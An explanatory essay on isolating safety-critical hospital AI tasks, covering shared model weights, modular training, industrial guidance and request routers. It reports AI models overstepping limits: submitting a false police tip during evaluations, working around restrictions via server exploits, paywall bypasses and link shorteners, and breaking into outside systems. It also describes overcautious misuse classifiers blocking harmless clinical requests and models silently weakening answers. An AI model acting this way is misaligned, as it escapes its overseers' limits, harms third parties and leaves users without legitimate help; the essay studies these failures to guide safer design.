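Anthropic's interpretability team studies how models work internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who hope to notice an unwanted change by reading a model's written reasoning will therefore have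 less of it to read.

So the hospital can't assume that a change to the chat will affect only the chat, or that the good conduct it sees there extends to the ward, though each is sometimes true.

### No boundary inside the weights

A partition holds no matter how badly the trivial program behaves, so an embedded engineer doesn't need to predict what that program will do. The hospital can build similar partitions around a general model with separate accounts, collections and servers. It can't enforce a comparable boundary inside the model, because training for either task can change weights that both depend on.

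Programs in cars and aircraft often share code. The brakes and the radio may use the same library to calculate square roots, and this isn't considered interference. Sharing a model is comparable as long as its weights stay fixed. The canteen chat can't damage the weights, just as the radio can't damage a library that it can only read. A hospital that stays on one fixed version of its model prevents training on one task from affecting another for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

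But engineers can share a library safely because each function has a written specification, and they can trace which programs call a function before they change it. Model weights have no such specification or list of callers. Keeping the change small doesn't solve this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment even with the smallest common kind of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and adds relatively few new ones. Some researchers are trying to divide the weights themselves. Anthropic, for instance, describes modules that people can switch off to remove dangerous knowledge, but the hospital can't do this with the model it rents.

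Fixed weights also expose the hospital to common-cause failure. Suppose the model misreads a handwritten "10 U" of insulin (ten units) as 100. It may write 100 units in the discharge letter, then miss the error because it misreads the note the same way when checking the dose. Using separate prompts and accounts for the two tasks doesn't make the check independent. The hospital would need a second check that fails for different reasons, such as a pharmacist or a simple program with a maximum dose for each drug.

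Under the embedded engineer's rule for shared systems, the weights therefore belong in tier 3 with the dose check. So does every change the provider makes to them, including one meant only to make the model better at casual conversation.

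## Isolating critical tasks

Because the weights belong in tier 3, the hospital has to decide how much the dose check should share with the other two tasks. Its options range from using a separate prompt to keeping the general model out of the critical path, the chain of steps that must work for the hospital to stop a dangerous dose. The table lists the options from weakest to strongest, and each row except the last includes the measures above it.

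| Option for the dose check | Interference channels it closes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own prompt, memory and documents | Text from one task turning up in another | Some engineering time | Tools, queues, batches and weights |
| Its own account and tool permissions | Another task changing the records it reads or using up its request limit | Administration | Queues at the provider, batches, weights, and any service that needs no login |
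| Reserved computing capacity | Delay caused by other traffic | Payment for idle capacity | Weights, and sometimes batches |
| Its own fixed copy of the model | Other users' caches and batches, and retraining for other tasks | Hardware or a private contract, and slower access to improvements | Every error already in the weights |
| A separately trained model | Shared weights and shared training | A second model to buy or train, and to assure | Errors that both models learned from similar data |
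| No general model in the critical path | All of them, if nothing the model writes feeds the path | Whatever only the general model could catch | Errors in conventional software and by people |

### ChatGPT Health's separate space

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, relies mainly on the first two measures. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a space inside ChatGPT with its own memory and custom instructions. OpenAI stores Health's conversations, files and connected apps separately from the user's other chats. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, users can connect medical records only in Health, and an app that already works with their ordinary chats needs new permission there.

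Health may use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, but Health conversations and memories never carry over to ordinary chats. This protects privacy, because a diagnosis discussed in Health will not appear in a work email drafted there.

Safety requires the opposite rule, because the danger to a critical task comes from the information that flows into it. Suppose a man mentions in an ordinary chat that he has stopped taking his blood thinner. He starts again a month later, then asks Health whether he can take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle. If Health relies on the old remark, its answer may leave out the risk of serious bleeding. But an ordinary chat may also contain the only mention of an allergy, so OpenAI's choice is defensible for the public, and users can change the memory settings.

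OpenAI says it stores ChatGPT Health data separately, but does not say that Health runs on separate model weights. Although OpenAI does not train its foundation models on Health conversations, if Health and ordinary chat run on the same model, a change made to that model for ordinary chat also applies to Health. OpenAI says Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and offers a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, for clinical settings.

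### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A separate prompt does not limit what a model can do with its tools. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and said it had never reached them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted it.

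Anyone sorting this work by the harm a wrong answer could do would have put it in tier 1, because nobody was going to rely on the answers. The work became critical because the model could reach a critical service. The hospital should therefore also check what each task's tools can reach, including services outside the hospital.

A separate account would not have prevented the tip, because anyone can use the form. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which covers a version of Claude that operates a web browser, recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. That protects the user's own accounts, but Claude can still submit public forms. To prevent this, engineers need to restrict network access, for example by limiting the task to a short list of sites or by giving it saved copies of web pages instead of live ones. Anthropic has since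 suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, all with minimal real-world impact so far. Claude submitted forms without authorisation, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. The company calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

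Embedded engineers usually design partitions to contain a program that malfunctions. A partition around a general model must also stop a model that finds another route to what the partition blocks. A filter that checks web addresses is weak because a shortened link hides the real address. Limiting the permissions of the model's account is much stronger, because rewording a request doesn't change those permissions.

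The hospital must also check that each boundary exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems from a test environment. The environment was supposed to be sealed, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

### Reserved capacity and dedicated copies

Reserved capacity is expensive because the hospital has to pay for enough to handle the busiest minute of the day. Suppose the pharmacy receives 2,000 prescriptions a day, with a peak of ten a minute during the morning round. The average is 1.4 a minute, so capacity sized for the peak is idle about 86% of the time. Fixed time slots on an aircraft computer waste capacity in the same way. The hospital can use the spare capacity for discharge letters, provided the server can interrupt a letter when a prescription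 arrives.

Reserved capacity can also prevent other customers' traffic from causing rounding differences between quiet and busy servers, but only if the contract provides separate servers rather than priority in a shared queue. Even on separate servers, the hospital's own traffic can cause these differences.

To get a dedicated copy, the hospital runs an open model on its own computers or pays a provider for a private installation. Retraining then affects the dose check only when the hospital installs a new version. However, the hospital has to pay for hardware and staff, and it goes without corrections until it installs them.

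Two copies of the same weights are isolated in operation. One can crash, slow down or receive a bad document without affecting the other. But they share every error that training left in the weights, so a second copy makes a poor backup for the first. Suppose the hospital has two copies check every prescription and warns the pharmacist if either finds a problem. The chance of missing an overdose is then

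P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

When one copy of the model misses an overdose, a second copy given the same prompt nearly always misses it too, because the same weights compute the same answer, apart from rounding and any randomness that the software adds. If each copy misses one overdose in 100, the pair therefore misses almost one in 100. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss one in 10,000. The second copy helps only against breakdowns, since a failed power supply in one server does not make the other fail.

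A separately trained model is less likely to repeat the first model's misses, though it probably still misses more than one in 100 of those overdoses. Two companies may train on much of the same public text, and a badly written prescription is equally misleading to both models. If the first model misses one in 100 overdoses and the second misses 30 of every 100 that the first misses, the pair misses three in 1,000. The hospital can estimate how often the second model repeats the first's misses by testing both on known overdoses, but it would need about 10,000 test cases to collect 100 that the first model misses.

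A small model trained only for dose checks may be affordable. However, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes separate models with different capabilities as prohibitively expensive at the scale of the most capable models, though it calls them the gold standard for controlling who can use which capability. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build the separation into a single model.

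### Boundaries inside the weights

A task adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train for one task while the original weights stay frozen. The hospital could train one adapter on discharge letters and another on dose checks, and have the server load the right one for each request. The dose check never uses the letter adapter, so training on letters cannot change it. If that training produces emergent misalignment, it affects only the letters.

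Giving each task its own adapter takes few extra resources, because many adapters can share one base model, and it keeps the hospital's fine-tuning for one task from affecting the others. All three tasks still share the base model, however, so a new version from the provider changes all of them at once. Roland and colleagues add that adapters may be too small to learn what a model learns in its original training.

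Some large models contain parts that look like compartments. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a selector sends each token to only a few of them. If one group of experts handled medicine and another handled small talk, engineers might be able to retrain one group without changing the other.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether such groups exist in Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion weights. Its selector picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert is always on. The researchers chose six groups of 16 experts that the selector favoured for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. They fixed their predictions in advance, then switched off one group at a time. A group counted as a module if switching it off reduced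 performance in its own subject more than switching off 16 random experts did, and reduced performance in any comparable subject by no more than a third as much as in its own.

Only the Arabic group passed the strict version of this test. Without it, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 8.2 to 49 on Arabic text and far less on other languages. Switching off the mathematics group lowered the mathematics score by 16 percentage points, but it also lowered the score on a broad reasoning test by 11 points. Those two figures come from only 25 and 80 questions. Spanish and mathematics also passed under a looser statistical rule, though Spanish barely did.

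The researchers suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share internal mechanisms. They tested only one model in depth, and none of their groups covered medicine or safety. But if they are right, the hospital may find it hard to separate its canteen chat from its dose check, because both use the same language and probably much of the same reasoning.

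Developers can also train a model to form compartments. *EMO* (2026) describes a method in which the selector chooses a pool of experts for each document, and all of the document's tokens must use experts from that pool. Groups of experts for different subjects can then form without anybody labelling the documents, and engineers should be able to run one group by itself.

*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar idea to retraining. Engineers update only the experts that one language uses and freeze everything else, including the parts that all languages share. This isolates the change only to the extent that other languages don't use those experts. In Command A+, even the Arabic and Spanish groups shared two of their 16 experts.

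*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a more direct approach, which limits the weights that training on each subject can change. For every batch of examples, training calculates a small correction to each weight. When the examples are about a chosen subject, the method blocks some of those corrections so that what the model learns about it collects in one region of the weights. Engineers can later delete that region.

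*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tested a version of this on biology, using a small model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For articles with other labels, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to recover, compared with 13 million after a common method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model. In a separate experiment on still smaller models, some information from unlabelled examples leaked into the general weights, though less in the larger of these models.

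Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion weights. They added small modules to a shared core, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off gave nearly the same result as training a model without that subject. Training the modular model took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models.

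Removing a topic's module never removes everything the model can do on that topic, because subjects overlap. In an earlier test on children's stories, the model without the module for one topic still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen those stories did as well as an ordinary model at 65%.

A provider could use these methods to remove detailed knowledge of drug doses from the canteen chat, so that a nurse who asks it about paracetamol is less likely to get a plausible answer. They would do much less to protect the dose check from the chat, because the core runs for every request and any training on conversation changes the core.

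The modules are not fully isolated either. In the experiment with virology and the other sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues let examples from a module's subject change the core half the time, which improves the model's grasp of the subject. In a fifth of the batches of general text, they also let the training change one randomly chosen module, so that the core would work equally well with modules on or off. These choices are sensible for limiting misuse, but an embedded engineer could not certify a memory partition that failed to isolate memory one time in five.

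### Language models in industrial plants

Operators of power stations, waterworks and factories also have to decide where to allow a general model. On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment. The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing of the document.

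The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard way to divide a plant's network into levels.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that alert operators to early signs of a fault |
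| 3 | Supervision of the site | Forecasts of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes, and analysis of plant data |

The table describes practice rather than setting a rule. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models are "typically used" at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. They are firmer about safety, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models can invent plausible but false information.

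The agencies also prefer that the plant push selected data or summaries out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant. If data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. Safety requires data to flow outward in this way, which is the reverse of the flow in ChatGPT Health. The hospital has to satisfy both safety and privacy, so nothing should pass between the canteen chat and the dose check in either direction.

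The advice is not binding, and the agencies wrote it for industry. It also leaves open whether a task like the dose check is only a recommendation or a safety decision. Level 3 includes recommendations to operators, and a dose warning is a recommendation that leaves the decision with the pharmacist. But if the pharmacist releases the drug because the model gave no warning, the model has in effect made the safety decision. The agencies list this among the risks, noting that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses.

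### An arrangement for the three hospital tasks

The hospital can combine several of these options.

| Task | Model and capacity | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: canteen chat | The provider's shared service, with its own account | Menus and the room calendar | Room bookings |
| B: discharge letters | The same service with a second account, on a fixed version if the provider offers one | The patient's record | A draft that only a doctor can send |
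| C: dose check | A conventional program on the hospital's own computers, plus a dedicated copy of a general model | The prescription, measurements, current medicines and clinicians' notes | A list of warnings on the pharmacist's screen |

The canteen chat does not need web access, and without that access it cannot send a form to anybody. The letters can wait an hour when the provider's servers are busy, so they do not need reserved capacity. However, a signed letter goes into the patient's record, where the dose check might read it when the patient returns. An error that the doctor overlooked would then look like an established fact. The dose check should therefore take its data from the original measurements and prescriptions, and ignore any text that the general model drafted.

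For the dose check, the hospital should keep using the general model but not rely on it for the warnings that must not fail. A conventional program issues those, using a maximum dose for each drug, adjusted for weight and kidney function. The program keeps working when the model provider's servers are down, and it does not use the model that writes the discharge letters. The general model checks the same prescription and adds warnings that the program cannot produce, for example when a doctor's note mentions that the patient's kidneys are failing but the latest blood test is a week old. The model cannot cancel the program's warnings, release a drug or edit the record.

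Leaving the general model out completely would give the strongest isolation and be easier to defend to an assessor, but it might be less safe for patients. If the model catches overdoses that the program cannot detect, removing it would make the hospital miss some of them.

Extra warnings can also do harm. If the model wrongly flags 5% of 2,000 prescriptions a day, the pharmacists get 100 false alarms, and they may start to click past the program's warnings as well. Separate servers don't prevent this, because the same pharmacists read both sets of warnings. The hospital can show the model's warnings in a separate list, and switch them off if false alarms exceed a rate set in advance.

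The model can also end up back in the critical path if managers find its warnings so useful that they cut pharmacy posts. The hospital would then need tier 3 evidence for the general model, which this arrangement was meant to avoid.

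## Routing requests by criticality

Each of the hospital's three tasks now has its own model access, account and permissions, but requests still have to reach the right one. A router handles this by deciding which model, settings or safeguards each request receives. If a question about morphine ends up in the canteen chat, the safeguards around the dose check don't protect the patient.

### Routing by entrance and by content

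A router can sort requests by where they come from. When the pharmacist opens the dose-check screen, the hospital's software attaches the dose check's prompt, account and model before the pharmacist types anything. The choice doesn't depend on the request's content, so engineers can test every entry point completely. This routing mainly fails when somebody uses the wrong entry point, such as when the nurse asks the canteen chat about paracetamol.

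A router can also route requests by content. A classifier, usually a small AI model that sorts text into categories, reads each message and picks a path. Open chats have to be routed this way because every request arrives through the same text box. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, imagine an assistant whose first three requests of the morning are to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's return policy and carry out an action on a customer's account. Somebody can fix a mistake in the note with a minute of retyping, but a mistake with the account may result in an action nobody authorised.

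The hospital can combine the two methods by using the entrance to set a minimum tier for each request and allowing the content router to move the request above that minimum but never below it. A routine-looking prescription entered through the dose check then keeps all of that tier's safeguards, and a question about paracetamol entered in the canteen chat can still move to a higher tier.

### How a content router learns

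Most content routers are built to save money. Engineers collect many requests, have each candidate model answer them, and grade the answers. They then train a small model to predict those grades from the request alone. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists several ways to make this prediction, including neural networks and methods that look up the most similar past requests. For each new request, the router predicts every candidate's grade and typically picks the model with the highest one. *RACER* (2026) points out that the predicted ranking can be wrong, and that for some requests no model in the pool has the right answer.

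A router for criticality needs its own training examples. People who know the work label each message as critical or not, and a classifier learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a new message is critical. Engineers choose a threshold, and any message whose estimated probability is above it gets more careful handling, such as a better model, a second check or a human reader. A lower threshold catches more critical messages but also flags more harmless ones.

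To see why a threshold tuned for cost is wrong for safety, suppose that the careful path costs an extra amount *c* per message and lowers the chance of a wrong answer to a critical message from 5% to 1%. If a wrong answer does harm worth *L*, the careful path is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.04 × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (0.04 × *L*).

If *c* is one cent and a wrong answer wastes $5 of staff time, the threshold should be 5%. If a wrong answer does $1 million of harm, the threshold should be one in 4 million, which means escalating nearly every request, since no classifier can estimate probabilities that finely. The classifier could be the same in both cases. A team that takes over a cost-saving router without changing its threshold in effect accepts the designer's guess about what an error costs.

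Abbas and colleagues would count wasted staff time and mistaken refunds as costs, but would set a maximum probability for each kind of severe error instead of assigning the harm a cost. They would reject any system that exceeds one of these limits, however low its costs.

Critical messages need their own error limit. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) describes a method that sets a limit on the overall error rate, then looks for the routing rule that uses the least computation while staying within it. On a multiple-choice test, the method divided questions between a small, fast Qwen model and a larger one that reasons at length. It used 12–19% less computation than a random split with the same error rate. But if a hospital set a 5% limit over all its messages, and one message in 100 was critical, the router could get every critical message wrong and still stay within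 the limit.

### One million messages

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are critical. Its router catches 95% of the critical messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore catches 9,500 critical messages and misses 500. It also raises 19,800 false alarms, because non-critical messages are far more common. Only about a third of its 29,300 flags are correct.

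The ordinary path gives a wrong answer to 5% of critical messages and the careful path to 1%. With the router, the expected number of errors is

9,500 × 1% + 500 × 5% = 95 + 25 = 120.

| Arrangement | Messages on the careful path | Errors on critical messages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything takes the ordinary path | 0 | 500 |
| Router catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 29,300 | 120 |
| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 108,900 | 104 |
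| Everything takes the careful path | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The router achieves 95% of the possible improvement while sending about 3% of the messages to the careful path. Whether the remaining 20 errors are acceptable depends on what the careful path costs. If it costs one extra cent per message, the router saves $9,707, or about $485 for each additional error, and no hospital should accept errors that can kill in order to save that amount. If the careful path includes a human reader at $2 a message, the router saves about $97,000 per additional error, which might prevent more harm if spent elsewhere in the hospital.

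The calculation assumes that the messages the router misses are no harder to answer than the others. They may well be harder, since odd wording can cause errors in both the router and the model that answers the message. If the ordinary path failed on 40% of the missed messages instead of 5%, the total would rise from 120 errors to 295. A hospital should measure the ordinary path's error rate on the messages that its router misses.

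Critical messages may also be much rarer than one in 100. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. In a million messages, the router in the example would catch 475 of the 500 with such signs and raise 19,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 43 would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

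### OpenAI's safety routing

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

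Testing had begun by late September. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley said that the system decided message by message whether to switch models, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress.

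In October, OpenAI switched to sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting (OpenAI, 2025). A slower model is not always more careful, and OpenAI had recently updated GPT-5 with help from clinicians. Experts compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. People whom the router moved off GPT-4o in such conversations therefore probably got a safer reply.

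Many users objected anyway. The Decoder reports that a user called Lex found in a technical review that the router often redirected harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's persona. Subscribers quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be free to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk.

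The complaint about harmless prompts is to be expected, because when critical messages are this rare, even a good router mostly redirects harmless ones. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because OpenAI could have reduced the annoyance with a visible notice and kept the same threshold. However, a notice could also have taught people to reword a message until the switch stopped happening.

OpenAI later removed the general router for users on the free and $5 plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. OpenAI says it withdrew GPT-4o, which many users had not wanted to leave, from the last remaining business plans after April 3, 2026. By May, the company's account of its work on sensitive conversations described training the default model to recognise danger and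 giving it more context. The account doesn't mention switching models, but OpenAI may still do so.

A missed flag matters less if the default model is good enough for critical conversations. With no router, lowering the default model's error rate from 5% to 2% would cut the errors in the example above from 500 to 200.

### Danger that builds over many messages

A router that evaluates each message separately can't detect a danger that builds slowly, like the taper plan alleged in the Wan lawsuit. *MultiTurnRoute* reports that none of the routers it surveys uses earlier turns in the conversation.

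*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) measured how much the spacing of warning signs matters. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking and answering a friend, and reveals five signs of trouble along the way, none of which amounts to a crisis alone. The researchers gave six models the same five signs, either together in the 21st message or spread across the conversation, and compared the replies with a standard that the support workers had set.

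GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68–97% and 59–87%. The study tested models rather than routers, but the models could read the whole conversation, and a router that reads one message at a time has less information.

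Peart and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Liu and others gave three assistants the same set of messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when the messages arrived separately, in 50.0% when they formed a five-turn conversation, and in 87.5% when the researchers combined them into one prompt. This suggests that combining the user's messages into a single text for the classifier to read would be a simple improvement.

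People make the same mistake. Peart and colleagues describe British reviews of domestic homicides in which police had based each risk assessment only on the latest incident. In six reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier assessments together.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, which is to carry some context forward in "safety summaries". These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model and kept for a limited time. With the new measures, safe responses in OpenAI's own difficult tests rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the signs were spread over separate conversations. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so it's impossible to say how many unsafe responses remain.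 The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which matters because an error in one could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later chats.

A classifier can also follow a whole conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested one on 662 conversations and compared it with expert annotators. On average, it first flagged danger within about two turns of where the experts did, and it did no worse in long conversations. When the experts disagreed with each other, they also differed by about two turns. However, 499 of the 662 conversations were unsafe, so the test is a poor guide to how many false alarms the classifier would raise in ordinary traffic, where danger is rare.

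*The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from an open-source router project, proposes a running risk score for each session, which is a moving average of its messages' scores. This is easy to add, but an average can never exceed the highest score in it. If five messages each score 0.2 and the alarm is set at 0.5, the running score stays at 0.2 and does not trigger the alarm. To catch cases like this, the router needs a sum, a lower alarm level or a classifier that reads the messages together.

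The same paper warns that switching models in the middle of a session leaves earlier mistakes in the conversation, where they can cause further errors. If the canteen chat has given a nurse a wrong paracetamol dose, the better model may base its answer on that dose. The hospital's router should therefore send the better model the nurse's own words and leave out the chat's earlier answers.

### Requests unlike the training examples

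Routers can look better in tests than they are in use. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) exam ​ines routers that send each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to give a harmful answer. It compares them with using a single model, chosen with the training data, for every request.

The result depended on how the requests were divided into training and test sets. With a random division, the router beat the best single model chosen in hindsight. When the test requests came from categories of harm absent from training, most of the benefit disappeared. With two models to choose from, routing lowered the average rate of harmful answers only from 23.0% to 22.3%. In 91% of those two-model comparisons, the router sent every unfamiliar request to the model the simple policy would have used.

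A hospital can't list in advance every way a canteen visitor might raise something critical, so the second kind of test is closer to its situation. The hospital can run a similar test by leaving whole subjects, such as allergies, out of the router's training and then checking how many questions on those subjects the router catches.

Bhatti and Vaddina also examined AI agents, which act through tools and may read hostile instructions in a tool's result. For these agents, even a perfect router could lower harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose a model before the agent started work. This is partly because the models already resisted most of the attacks, and partly because the hostile instructions arrive after the router has chosen. Abbas and colleagues therefore want systems to be able to escalate a request later, for example when the documents the model retrieves contradict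 each other.

### Requests that go to a weaker model

Some routers deliberately choose the less capable model to prevent users from harming other people. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers redirected all requests related to biology and cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company gave the classifier a wide safety margin, which also caught requests that were almost certainly harmless.

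In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%, and clinicians could get more help from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

When GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block a prompt, users can choose to retry it on a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI offers this option because the safeguards also get in the way of harmless work. They block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

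Designers use a wide margin in misuse routing for the same reason they use a low threshold for criticality, which is that they accept many false alarms to avoid a few terrible misses. But a false alarm in criticality routing costs some money, whereas one in misuse routing may leave the user without a good answer. The two routers therefore conflict on a critical medical request, because the criticality router tries to send it to a stronger model and the misuse router may keep it from one.

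Suppose a child arrives at the hospital after swallowing an organophosphate pesticide. The antidote is atropine, given repeatedly in doses far above the usual ones. Checking the dose on this prescription is as critical as any dose check in the hospital, but the prompt mentions a poison related to nerve agents, and toxicology is one of the subjects that still trigger the fallback. The classifiers also examine more than the pharmacist's question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that similar checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results.

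The child may come to no harm if the weaker model takes over. The capability gap that worries Anthropic concerns advanced biological research, and Opus 5 may check atropine doses just as well. General capability is also a poor guide to safe answers. On the 1,100 high-risk medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small Llama model fine-tuned for medicine gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the much larger Grok 4.3. Some of those questions test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the results don't show which model is better at checking doses. The hospital therefore has to run its own dose tests on both the main model and the fallback.

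It is worse if a blocked request gets no answer at all. Anthropic's apps switch to the fallback model automatically and display a notice, but a hospital that connects its own software to Opus 5 or 5.5 has to set up the fallback itself. Until it does, a blocked request returns HTTP status code 200, which means success, and a note that the model stopped. If the hospital's program only searches the reply for warnings, it will find none and show the pharmacist a screen with no warnings. To prevent this, the program has to treat a missing answer as a warning. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the automatic server-side fallback is not available through Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, where customers need additional software for the same effect.

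The hospital also has to know which model replied, because its evidence about one model doesn't cover another. Users could not always tell. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first weakened its answers to certain requests about advanced AI development without notifying the user. After protests, Anthropic made those fallbacks visible and called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison reproduces. The company had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones, so visible safeguards take longer to make robust. Hiding them does help against attackers, but a deployer can't assure a critical task if the model behind it may change without notice.

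In the case of the poisoned child, the conventional program that checks maximum doses works regardless of what the classifier does. The program may flag the unusually large dose of atropine, and the pharmacist can then look up the treatment for poisoning. A hospital that relied only on the general model would need the provider to agree to let clinical toxicology requests through.

### The router's own tier

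A content router that guards a critical tier must meet that tier's standard, for the same reason that the operating system separating partitions must. If the hospital relies on the router to identify the message from the visitor whose father has collapsed, and the router misses it, a tier 3 message stays on a path that the hospital has assured only to tier 1. The router therefore belongs in tier 3, even if most of the messages it reads are trivial. Abbas and colleagues argue similarly that a router in live use is a safety policy, since it decides what competence, evidence and oversight each request receives.

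Applied strictly, this would rule out most content routers, because nobody can prove that a classifier recognises every emergency in every language.

The requirement is easier to meet if the hospital sends every message to the careful path unless the router classifies it as trivial. False alarms then affect only cost, and so do router crashes and uncertain classifications. The high standard of evidence applies only to the claim that the messages the router clears are trivial, and the hospital can make that claim very narrow. For example, visitors could press a button for today's menu or pick a free room from a list, and ordinary software could clear those requests without reading any free text.

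The default doesn't help when the router confidently misclassifies a message, such as a question about speaking more fluently in job interviews. The hospital can avoid such errors only by clearing less free text, which makes the router less useful.

The careful path also needs enough capacity to handle every request if the router fails and everything defaults to it. In the example with a million messages, it normally receives 29,300, so its load would rise 34-fold. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its limits may cut context, switch off a verifier or let queues grow, so the safe default could disable the safeguards it was meant to provide. If the canteen's overflow went to the model that checks doses, a failure in the canteen's router could delay a warning about morphine.

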